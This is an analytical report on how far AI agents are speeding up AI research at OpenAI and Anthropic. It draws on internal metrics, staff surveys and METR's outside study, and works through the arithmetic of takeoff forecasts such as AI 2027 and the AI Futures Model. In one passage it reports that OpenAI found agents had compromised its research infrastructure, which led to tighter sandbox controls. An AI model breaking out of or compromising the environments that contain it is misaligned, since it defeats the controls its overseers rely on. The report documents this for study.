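Success rates are a closer measure of research results than runtime. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. October's rates varied widely by type of task: 79% for monitoring training runs, 72% for answering technical questions, 35% for launching training runs, 29% for building environments to train or evaluate models, and 25% for writing code to run models efficiently.

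An improvement has to pass through every stage before it reaches a model, so the stages where agents help least limit the overall gain.

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks succeeded, estimated how long each would have taken a person, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación*, 2026).

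Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses these success rates to argue that AI is much less capable in real research than on benchmarks. After adjusting for ambiguous and impossible requests, he estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks that take about 16 minutes. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark put that task length 33 times higher. METR bases its task times on generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast. This difference explains much of the gap but not all of it.

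Naam also finds that the length of task that agents complete with 80% reliability has grown slowly, but this depends on the threshold. When a logistic curve is fitted to each month's two success rates, the 80% length rises from about 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October, while the 50% length rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months (own arithmetic, using the geometric midpoint of each range of task lengths). These estimates are very rough because each curve is fitted to only two points. They suggest that agents have become much better at long tasks but still fail at a fair number of short ones.

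OpenAI also tracks the number of experiments per active experimenter, which in August 2026 was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The number rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly. Either change could have caused the increase. If research compute tripled in a year while staff grew 1.6x, each researcher could run 1.9 times as many experiments of the same size without any help from AI (own arithmetic; the tripling is an assumption). The count would also rise if experiments got smaller or if agents reran identical code, as Mythos did at Anthropic.

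To separate the effect of agents from that of compute, OpenAI would have to compare researchers who have the same compute but use agents to different degrees, and measure how much they learn from each experiment. Only the extra experiments that result from using agents count towards a speedup due to AI.

Some of the evidence for faster work doesn't have this problem. Daily requests to OpenAI's internal technical support fell by more than half after January, according to Finance.ua. One team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because agents now do much of the troubleshooting. Researchers probably wait less for help, but OpenAI has not estimated how much time this saves.

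### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

The November report also includes a survey that comes closer to measuring a speedup. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45, makes it possible to convert these answers. If 30% is the most a team would give up, it expects to make the same progress with agents and 70% of its compute as without agents and with all of it. The software speedup *m* from the agents must then offset the loss:

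*m · 0.7<sup>0.45</sup> = 1, so m = 1.17*

For headcount, 60% of the staff with agents must match the full staff without them. That is a parallel speedup of 1/0.6, or 1.67. Taking the square root gives a serial speedup of 1.29, and raising that to the power of 0.55 gives 1.15.

| Median answer | Serial labour speedup | Software progress speedup | Total progress speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of team compute | 1.34x | 1.17x | 1.12x |
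| 40% of team headcount | 1.29x | 1.15x | 1.10x |

All figures in the table are this report's calculations, with software's share set at two thirds. With the same constants, it would be worth giving up 87% of a team's compute or 96% of its staff to get agents that doubled total progress. The two survey answers would agree exactly if the labour exponent were 0.58. This supports Greenblatt's guess of 0.55, but only weakly, because the result also depends on the square root.

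Trade-off questions have an advantage over estimates of speed because nobody would give up colleagues to keep low-value work. METR's example of such work is an unimportant dashboard built quickly.

The answers may still be too high, because a team that could choose what to lose would drop its least useful experiments and least productive members, so 40% of the headcount may be much less than 40% of the labour. Projects planned around agents would also stall if the agents disappeared overnight, which makes agents look more valuable over three months than they would after people had readjusted. The answers may instead be too low if people were reluctant to give up colleagues, whose knowledge a team can't replace in three months. The question also covers only frontier coding agents, so respondents who expected to keep older agents or chatbots were valuing the latest tools, not AI assistance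 as a whole.

The median also leaves out how much the heaviest users gain. Researchers at the 90th percentile use almost ten times as much agent time, by value, as the median researcher. If their gains are also much larger, the average speedup is higher than the median answer.

Another poll in the November report suggests a higher value. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer's help combined with a 2024 model. If an engineer's help is worth as much as another researcher, these 27 value the model more than a doubling of staff, whereas the headcount answer implies a factor of only 1.67. They probably value a mid-career engineer less than another researcher, so the two results may be compatible. Even a doubling of staff would raise the software speedup only to 1.21 (own arithmetic). Respondents in both polls were judging trades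 they have never had to make.

### Progress on OpenAI's own index

OpenAI measures output with an internal version of the ECI that combines public benchmarks with some of its own. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on this index since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024.

Dividing one by the other gives 1.17, which is also the software speedup implied by the compute question. The match is a coincidence, because the index measures the observed speedup of total progress, while the survey estimates a counterfactual speedup of software.

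The ratio is also unreliable because the two indexes use different benchmarks. OpenAI cautions that its models score higher on its own version than on the original, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. A constant difference in scores would not affect the rate of progress, but if OpenAI's version favours the company's newest models by three points more than its older ones, that would account for the entire gap between 16.4 and 14 points a year over the 15 months to November 2026, and so for the apparent acceleration (own arithmetic).

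OpenAI has also published scores for how well its models, before any post-training, predict unseen text and code. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a more recent model that solved long-standing mathematical problems about 0.76. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and has improved greatly since GPT-5.3. Because the measure excludes post-training, it does not reflect most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. The test data are also limited, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

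OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI's interviews with researchers about where ideas came from fit this account. Pre-training researchers credited every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said their idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited all the ideas they named to people. AI can also speed up progress by implementing human ideas, so these interviews don't rule out a substantial contribution from AI.

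### When OpenAI restricted its own compute

In July and August 2026, OpenAI restricted some of its training for safety reasons. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the system of isolated software environments it uses for training. It brought the system back with much tighter controls and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. OpenAI still had the chips, but researchers could not use them for this work without a secure environment.

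The next restriction had a different effect. On August 7, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. It then required researchers to run Astra only in higher-security environments. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other classes rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the decline.

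These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total GPU use in those workloads fell by only 2% (own arithmetic). Researchers had other uses for nearly all the chips they could no longer use for Astra, as one would expect if compute was scarce. Restricting one class of models therefore need not reduce a lab's total use of compute. OpenAI argues that debates about the pace of AI should consider where restricted compute goes.

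The replacement work was probably less valuable, since researchers could have moved the chips earlier if they had expected more from it. How much less depends on whether researchers need near-frontier experiments, which is disputed. If they can learn as much from smaller models, a 2% cut in experiment compute slows software progress by about 1%. If they could learn only from Astra-class experiments, the 59.2% cut would reduce software progress to about two thirds of its former pace under Greenblatt's rule, even though nearly all the chips remained in use (own arithmetic).

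## METR's study of Anthropic in November 2026: an observed doubling and its causes

Unlike OpenAI, which decided for itself what to measure and publish, Anthropic let an outside group, METR, study its internal data for eleven weeks. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the use of AI in research probably caused most of the acceleration. The second conclusion is harder for outsiders to judge because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version.

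### What METR had access to

Between August 12 and October 29, METR put the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees on the study, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents, and past efficiency gains in pre-training and reinforcement learning. METR also saw which employees Anthropic credited with which advances, and interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic excluded some especially sensitive topics from the interviews and withheld a small amount of other information.

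Two Anthropic researchers helped throughout the study by collecting data, running analyses and commenting on METR's work. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the company's acceleration. Their help made the study better informed, but METR therefore relied partly on Anthropic to interpret Anthropic's data.

### The change in slope after October 2025

METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the company had used to assess Mythos Preview. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

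METR's overall judgement is less precise than the measurement. It thinks progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The confidence interval covers statistical error within one method of analysis, while the wider range also allows for doubts about the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices of method gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The project team disagreed, though most settled on roughly a doubling.

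The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. The other is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison misleading. Comparing Anthropic with other companies is also less exact than comparing its own models, because little data connects the index's internal benchmarks to other companies' public scores, according to the summary page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

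The ratio depends on the baseline, and METR notes that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a typical pace for those years were 25% faster, the ratio would be 1.5 instead of 1.9 (own arithmetic). The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, where AI companies can train their models most effectively. However, METR also found signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and that the index has sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world impact.

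### Three models the public had not seen

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7x. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026, respectively.

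The internal models help distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. Mowshowitz thinks they rule out the view that Mythos was a one-off step and that progress otherwise continued at its old speed, though he notes that outsiders who looked only at released models could argue for it.

If Mythos gave Anthropic a one-time gain worth six months of progress and the old pace then returned, the company would have made 1.5 years of progress in the year, and its newest models would lie on a line parallel to the old trend (own arithmetic). A steeper line through several later models is evidence against a one-time gain. But three models are a small sample, and Anthropic presumably built them with many of the same methods, so they aren't three independent tests.

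The unreleased models also show that public data can lag behind a company's progress. If a company holds back its best models for longer than before, it will appear from outside to have slowed down, even if its research has sped up.

### Splitting the 1.9x among its causes

The observed 1.9x is a speedup of total progress. The software speedup *m* needed to produce it depends on whether training compute also began to grow faster. If the software share *s* is two thirds and compute growth did not change, *m* must be 2.35. If compute growth doubled on a log scale, for example from 4x a year to 16x, *m* only needs to be 1.85 (own arithmetic).

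METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so 2.35 is the relevant figure. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* puts software's share of progress at perhaps 60% or 80%, which would make the software speedup 2.5 or 2.1. A 50% share would make it 2.8 (own arithmetic).

Training compute has been ruled out, but other causes are possible. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) summarises METR's reasoning about them. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but they can't explain why it has lasted so long. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's part has grown since. Its best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

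AI speeds up total progress 1.72x if it accounts for 80% of the additional 0.9, and 1.45x if it accounts for only half. The table applies both shares to other values that METR considers possible. The calculations are this report's own and assume that *s* is two thirds and compute growth is unchanged.

| Observed speedup of total progress | Software progress speedup | AI-attributable total, if AI causes half | AI-attributable total, if AI causes 80% |
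|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (low end of METR's judgement) | 1.45x | 1.15x | 1.24x |
| 1.4x (models from all developers) | 1.6x | 1.2x | 1.32x |
| 1.9x (Anthropic's models) | 2.35x | 1.45x | 1.72x |
| 3x (high end of METR's judgement) | 4x | 2x | 2.6x |

The 80% is for October 2026, whereas the 1.9x is an average over the preceding year. If AI's share of the additional progress rose steadily from 20% to 80% over that year, it averaged 50%. AI would then have made total progress 1.45 times as fast over the year, and 1.72 times as fast by the end of it (own arithmetic, assuming a constant total speedup).

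Splitting an acceleration into shares also assumes that its causes add up, but the causes of faster research often multiply. If AI doubled the pace of software research and everything else raised it by a factor of 1.175, together they would give the required 2.35. Total progress would run 1.67 times as fast with AI alone and 1.12 times as fast with the other causes alone. Those separate gains add up to only 0.78 of the total gain of 0.9, and the rest comes from the two effects multiplying (own arithmetic).

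Experiment compute could be one of the other causes. METR's most definite finding on compute concerns the growth of training runs, but a lab that adds chips for experiments can also improve its software faster. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, with labour unchanged, experiment compute would have to be 6.7 times its trend level to make software progress 2.35 times as fast. But 1.3 times the trend level would explain the fifth of the acceleration that METR doesn't attribute to AI (own arithmetic).

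### Whether AI assistance could have done this much

In interviews, employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. AI's work on its own has mattered less so far, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. The interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but METR treats the surveys as very weak evidence, partly because employees answered them quickly.

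In October, staff reported an average productivity gain of 12x, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If 12x were the serial labour speedup of the whole company, total progress would be 2.9 times as fast as without AI, using Greenblatt's constants (own arithmetic). The observed 1.9x is therefore plausible even if employees considerably overestimated their gains.

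The doubling is harder to explain because research has diminishing returns. For that reason, and because progress also depends on growing compute, METR had expected no marked acceleration without a remarkable increase in some other input. The calibration of Cunningham and colleagues, in which research effort and software efficiency would both triple each year without AI's help, gives an idea of how large that increase would have to be. If Anthropic's labour speedup rose smoothly from an assumed 2x in October 2025 to 12x a year later, the company would make about 1.5 years of total progress in that year, using Greenblatt's other constants (this report's calculation). That result is more consistent with an AI contribution of about half than with one of 80%, and it assumes that the employees' 12x figure is accurate.

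Several things could explain the gap. The rate at which ideas get harder to find may be lower than the calibration assumes, research may depend less on experiments than Greenblatt's exponent implies, or the index may exaggerate progress. AI may also improve research in ways that a labour speedup doesn't capture, such as by choosing better experiments, as TasteVal suggests. The public evidence doesn't show which of these matters most.

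Outside estimates had been much lower. *My picture of the present in AI* had put the serial speedup of engineering at 1.6x and the speedup of overall progress at 1.15x to 1.2x. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected no more than 1.3x for 2026. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's result surprised so many people.

### The redactions and the question of bottlenecks

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether the findings depended on the removed information. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers.

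Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that describing exactly what drives the speedup would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR worries about. He added that he shares many of METR's conclusions and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though it is hard to tell by how much.

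The redactions matter most for METR's forecast. METR found no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This finding bears directly on the dispute over whether more research labour can make up for limited compute, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see which chips were scarce or how METR reached this finding.

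METR isn't confident in this finding either. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Also, a lab whose compute is still growing quickly may not hit a limit that it would hit if that growth stopped. The finding therefore doesn't show that software could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips, which is the case Forethought and Tadepalli model.

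METR says that the redacted evidence informed its conclusions more than most of what it could publish. It also says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the public argument is only the part it was allowed to make and that a stronger case exists, but the redacted evidence does not necessarily give stronger support to the same conclusions. Readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

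### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration is a doubling of the pace of progress. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

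METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

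Anthropic's later statements put it progressively closer to the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before he wrote, put the speedup at 1.5x or more. In early November, Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report, argues that it already has. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads the July version of Anthropic's policy as setting two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI's automation of research must also plausibly be responsible, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

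On the first condition, the ratio of 1.9 is below two, but by far less than the uncertainty in the estimate. If METR's confidence interval is treated as a probability distribution, the chance that the ratio is above two is about 40% (own arithmetic, assuming a roughly log-normal shape on either side of 1.9). The policy also counts an expected doubling, and METR found that AI's contribution was growing, which favours Cotra's position. The choice of baseline favours Anthropic's, because the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI's help and METR suspects that Anthropic's earlier pace was unusually slow.

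The outcome could depend on which of two ways the second condition is read. In Cotra's version, the whole acceleration counts if AI is a plausible explanation for it, and METR's 80% would clearly satisfy that. A stricter reading would require AI alone to double the pace. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, total progress would then have to be 2.25 times as fast as before, which has about a 20% chance by the same calculation. If AI causes half, it would have to be three times as fast (own arithmetic).

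METR's baseline already includes some help from AI, so measuring against research without any AI gives a slightly larger speedup. Amodei put that help at perhaps 5% for mid-2025. If that figure applied to the whole baseline, an AI-attributable speedup of 1.72x over the earlier period would become 1.8x (own arithmetic). Anthropic's position that it had not quite crossed the threshold was therefore still defensible in November on the strict reading, but it was hard to defend on Cotra's reading, at least as a confident claim.

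Mowshowitz agrees that progress had roughly doubled, and he objects more to the secrecy than to the exact figure. He credits Anthropic for allowing the study at all but would have preferred fewer redactions. He wants the US Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release a separate analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands in relation to its policy.

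### What the public trends show

Anyone can examine benchmark data on all developers' released models, though these data can't replace METR's access. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four capability metrics for acceleration. It fitted several curves to each, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. It then compared how well each curve predicted results not used in the fit. This matters because a curve that can bend will nearly always match past data better than a straight line, even if the bend is only noise.

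The three metrics that showed an acceleration were the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematical ability. The public acceleration began much earlier than the one METR found at Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in the ECI to April 2024, when the best score began to grow 90% faster. The time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

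Both accelerations are increases of 90%, or a ratio of 1.9, but they are different events. Epoch AI compares the best models from any developer before and after April 2024. METR compares Anthropic's models before and after October 2025. Its baseline starts in March 2024, so nearly all of it falls after the change that Epoch AI found. If Anthropic had kept pace with the field throughout, its current progress would be about 3.6 times as fast as the field's before April 2024 (own arithmetic).

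Progress on the ECI nearly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI systems could do little research. This is consistent with METR's view that non-AI causes mattered a great deal in late 2025. METR's case for AI's role depends on the later months, for which it could find no other cause large enough to sustain the pace.

A new acceleration shows up slowly in the public index because individual scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval spans half a year of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. If the field suddenly sped up by a factor of 1.9, the best model would be only about six points above the old trend after six months. At METR's ratio of 1.4 for all developers, a six-point lead over the old trend would take more than a year (own arithmetic). An unbroken public trend is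 therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed inside the leading companies.

Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's may also measure somewhat different abilities. Todd found no clear explanation for why they diverge. His best guess is that Anthropic's includes more programming and agent tasks, while the top scores on Epoch AI's are driven by progress in mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely because programming agents matter more for a feedback loop in AI research. If he is right about what the indexes contain, a 1.9x speedup on Anthropic's could overstate how much faster AI is improving at other tasks.

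## From speedup to date: AI 2027, the AI Futures Model and a simpler model

To turn the 1.9x pace that METR found at Anthropic into a date for a milestone, a forecaster has to estimate how much progress remains and how the pace will change along the way.

### Dividing the remaining progress by the pace

Suppose a milestone is five years away at the baseline pace, software supplies 60% of progress, and AI makes software progress twice as fast. Training compute grows no faster than before, so the total speedup is 0.6 · 2 + 0.4, or 1.6, and the wait is 3.1 years rather than 2.5. If the growth of training compute halves at the same time, the total speedup is 0.6 · 2 + 0.4 · 0.5, or 1.4, and the wait is 3.6 years. The wait could approach six years if software also slowed in proportion to compute, as it does in the long run in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

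When the speedup changes over time, the forecaster has to add up progress until it reaches five baseline years:

*∫ [s·m(t) + (1 − s)·k] dt = 5 years*

Here *m(t)* is the software progress speedup at time *t*, and *k* is the growth of training compute relative to its trend. The table gives the wait for several paths. I calculated these waits with *s* at 0.6, assuming that slower compute growth does not affect software progress.

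| Path of software research | Wait, compute growth on trend | Wait, compute growth halved |
|---|---|---|
| No speedup | 5.0 years | 6.3 years |
| Software progress twice as fast throughout | 3.1 years | 3.6 years |
| Software progress 1.2x as fast at first, with the gain doubling every year | 3.4 years | 3.7 years |
| Software progress 2x as fast at first, with the gain doubling every year | 2.1 years | 2.2 years |
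| Research effort doubles once, with diminishing returns | 4.6 years | 5.8 years |
| Research effort 2x at first, with the gain doubling every year and diminishing returns | 3.8 years | 4.4 years |

The "gain" is the part of the speedup above 1x. If it doubles each year, a speedup of 1.2x grows to 1.4x after one year and 1.8x after two. Although this speedup starts small, it brings the milestone almost as soon as a constant 2x speedup does.

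Diminishing returns make a larger difference. The last two rows use the calibration of Cunningham and colleagues, under which a single doubling of research effort saves less than five months because its effect soon fades. Forecasters who report a "2x speedup" therefore need to say whether AI doubles research effort at a given moment or keeps software improving twice as fast for years.

### What the AI 2027 multiplier multiplies

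*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to automate its own research. By early 2026, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI assistants. The ratio of these two speeds, here 1.5, is called the AI R&D progress multiplier.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the multiplier by comparing two versions of the leading company, only one of which may use AI to improve its algorithms. If the company with AI achieves in one week what the other achieves in five, the multiplier is 5. Neither company may scale up its compute significantly, and the appendix suggests a limit of about 1%. The multiplier is therefore a software progress speedup that counts only the effect of AI.

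Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that about half of current progress comes from training compute. On that assumption, 50% faster algorithmic progress makes total progress 25% faster (own arithmetic). In a forecasting study, METR (2025) instead asked about a threefold acceleration in effective compute, which includes both software and training compute. At that rate, a year's worth of progress at the 2018–2024 pace takes four months. If *s* is one half, this requires a software speedup of 5x (own arithmetic), so a forecast of "3x" for effective compute and one of "5x" for software can describe the same event.

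The table shows the multipliers after AI automates coding. I calculated the total speedups, assuming that *s* is one half and training compute stays on trend.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Total progress speedup | Human-only years to the next milestone | Forecast years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 13 | 19 | 0.3 |
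| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 126 | 95 | 0.16 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | 1,000 | – | – |

A superhuman coder matches the company's best engineer at any coding task, but works faster and costs little enough to run in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same criteria for all of AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median. Artificial superintelligence is far better than the best people at every cognitive task.

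Human-only years are the time people would need to reach the next milestone without AI's help and with a fixed supply of hardware. Because these years contain no progress from compute, dividing them directly by the multiplier is correct. The multiplier rises exponentially from *m<sub>1</sub>* to *m<sub>2</sub>* as the company covers the distance, so *Y* human-only years take

*Y · (1/m<sub>1</sub> − 1/m<sub>2</sub>) / ln(m<sub>2</sub>/m<sub>1</sub>)*

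This gives 0.30 years for the 19 years between multipliers of 25 and 250, and 0.16 years for the 95 years after that (own arithmetic). Both match the table. For the first step, it gives 0.4 years instead of the table's 0.3, probably because the forecast includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

The conversion is sound, but the distances are guesses. The 80% interval for the 19-year estimate runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and the interval for the 95-year estimate runs from 2.4 to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

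### How experiments limit the multiplier

A superhuman coder would speed up coding about 100x but research only 5x, because researchers would still wait for experiments. Most of the remaining gain would come from using chips better. The company could move compute to its most valuable project whenever that project had an experiment ready (a gain of 1.5x to 3x), design smaller experiments (1.2x to 2x), and catch bugs or stop failed runs early (1.2x to 2x).

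The calculation for the superhuman researcher starts from two informal polls about compute. Six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that their work would run at 60% of its current speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier researchers, who depend more on experiments. If everyone worked 30 times as fast, each working hour would have a thirtieth of the compute, and they estimate that this would reduce the 30x speedup to about 7x. (By my arithmetic, their formula gives 7.7x.) Having 30 times the staff multiplies the speedup by 3, and raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplies it by another 2.5. The loss of diversity among near-identical copies then roughly halves the result, to about 26x.

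By my calculation, the 40% figure implies an exponent of 0.40 on experiment compute, close to Greenblatt's guess of 0.45. Both are judgements, so the agreement means little. The 5x for coders comes from multiplying separate gains, and the same method gives 417x for researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected 417x as too high and acknowledge that this result also casts doubt on the 5x.

The multiplier at the start of the scenario also rests on little evidence. In late 2024 the forecasters surveyed four researchers from frontier AI companies, who put the speedup of algorithmic progress across their whole company at about 1.1x to 1.2x. A fifth answer, from early 2025, was 2x. The forecasters used lower values on the scenario's website, 1.05x for December 2024 and 1.13x for April 2025. They explained that respondents tend to underestimate how much less research progress speeds up than labour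 does, and that at least two seemed to confuse the two speedups. The website's values are also relative to research using 2023 AI, while the survey question used 2022 AI as the baseline.

AI 2027 forecasts the arrival of the superhuman coder with a separate model, in which training compute keeps growing. The model's code averages the speeds of software and compute progress, which is the total-progress formula with *s* set to one half. When a reader removed the speedups that AI provides before that milestone, the median forecast of one version moved from about the end of 2028 to March 2031.

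### The AI Futures Model, step by step

The forecasters have since combined the two models in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025). A company in this model divides its compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and AI coders.

The calculation begins with coding labour. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks and becomes more efficient at those it can already do. The company assigns people and AI to the tasks where they help most. Tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of about 0.33, so the ones AI can't do limit the gain from automating the rest. The model then takes roughly the square root of total coding labour to allow for losses when many coders work in parallel.

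Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can carry out, *X*:

*X = [α·(K<sup>0.65</sup>)<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)·(L<sup>0.5</sup>)<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>*

*K* is experiment compute, *L* is total coding labour and *α* is the weight on compute. The median value of *ρ* is about −0.155, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.87. Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by research taste, *q*. The model assumes that someone at the 99.9th percentile of taste learns 3.7 times as much per experiment as the median researcher. AI replaces human judgement wherever AI has better taste.

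Research effort then improves software efficiency:

*dA/dt ∝ q · X · A<sup>1−β</sup>*

Better software and more training compute raise effective compute, which improves both coding and research taste, and the cycle repeats. In the original version, the forecasters extrapolated METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. An Automated Coder is an AI good enough that a company with it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Later milestones include an AI with the research taste of the best human researcher and one that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

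### How much unlimited coding labour would help

Two estimates determine how strongly compute limits research: how much research would slow down with a tenth of the experiment compute, and how fast it would go with unlimited coding labour. The 90% interval for the second is 2 to 201 times the current speed, with a geometric midpoint of 20 times. If unlimited coding labour would make research go at 20 times its current speed, the formula implies that a tenth of the compute would slow it to 38% of its current speed, close to the 40% in AI 2027 (own arithmetic, with the median *ρ*).

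The table shows how fast research approaches the ceiling (own arithmetic, with *ρ* at −0.155 and experiment compute and taste unchanged).

| Coding labour | Ceiling of 2x | Ceiling of 20x | Ceiling of 201x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.1x | 1.5x | 1.9x |
| 100x | 1.2x | 2.1x | 3.3x |
| 1,000,000x | 1.6x | 6.1x | 19x |

Even with a million times the coding labour, the research speedup stays far below a ceiling of 20x. The ceiling therefore matters less over the next few years than the weight on compute and the loss from parallel work.

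Taste is outside the formula for *X*, so better taste multiplies research effort even without more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, progress can therefore accelerate through taste alone if the growth of *q* outpaces the rising difficulty of finding improvements. With Lifland's median values, taste doubles 0.248 times for each doubling of software efficiency, while *β* is 0.315, so each doubling of the research speedup takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, however, the doublings get shorter.

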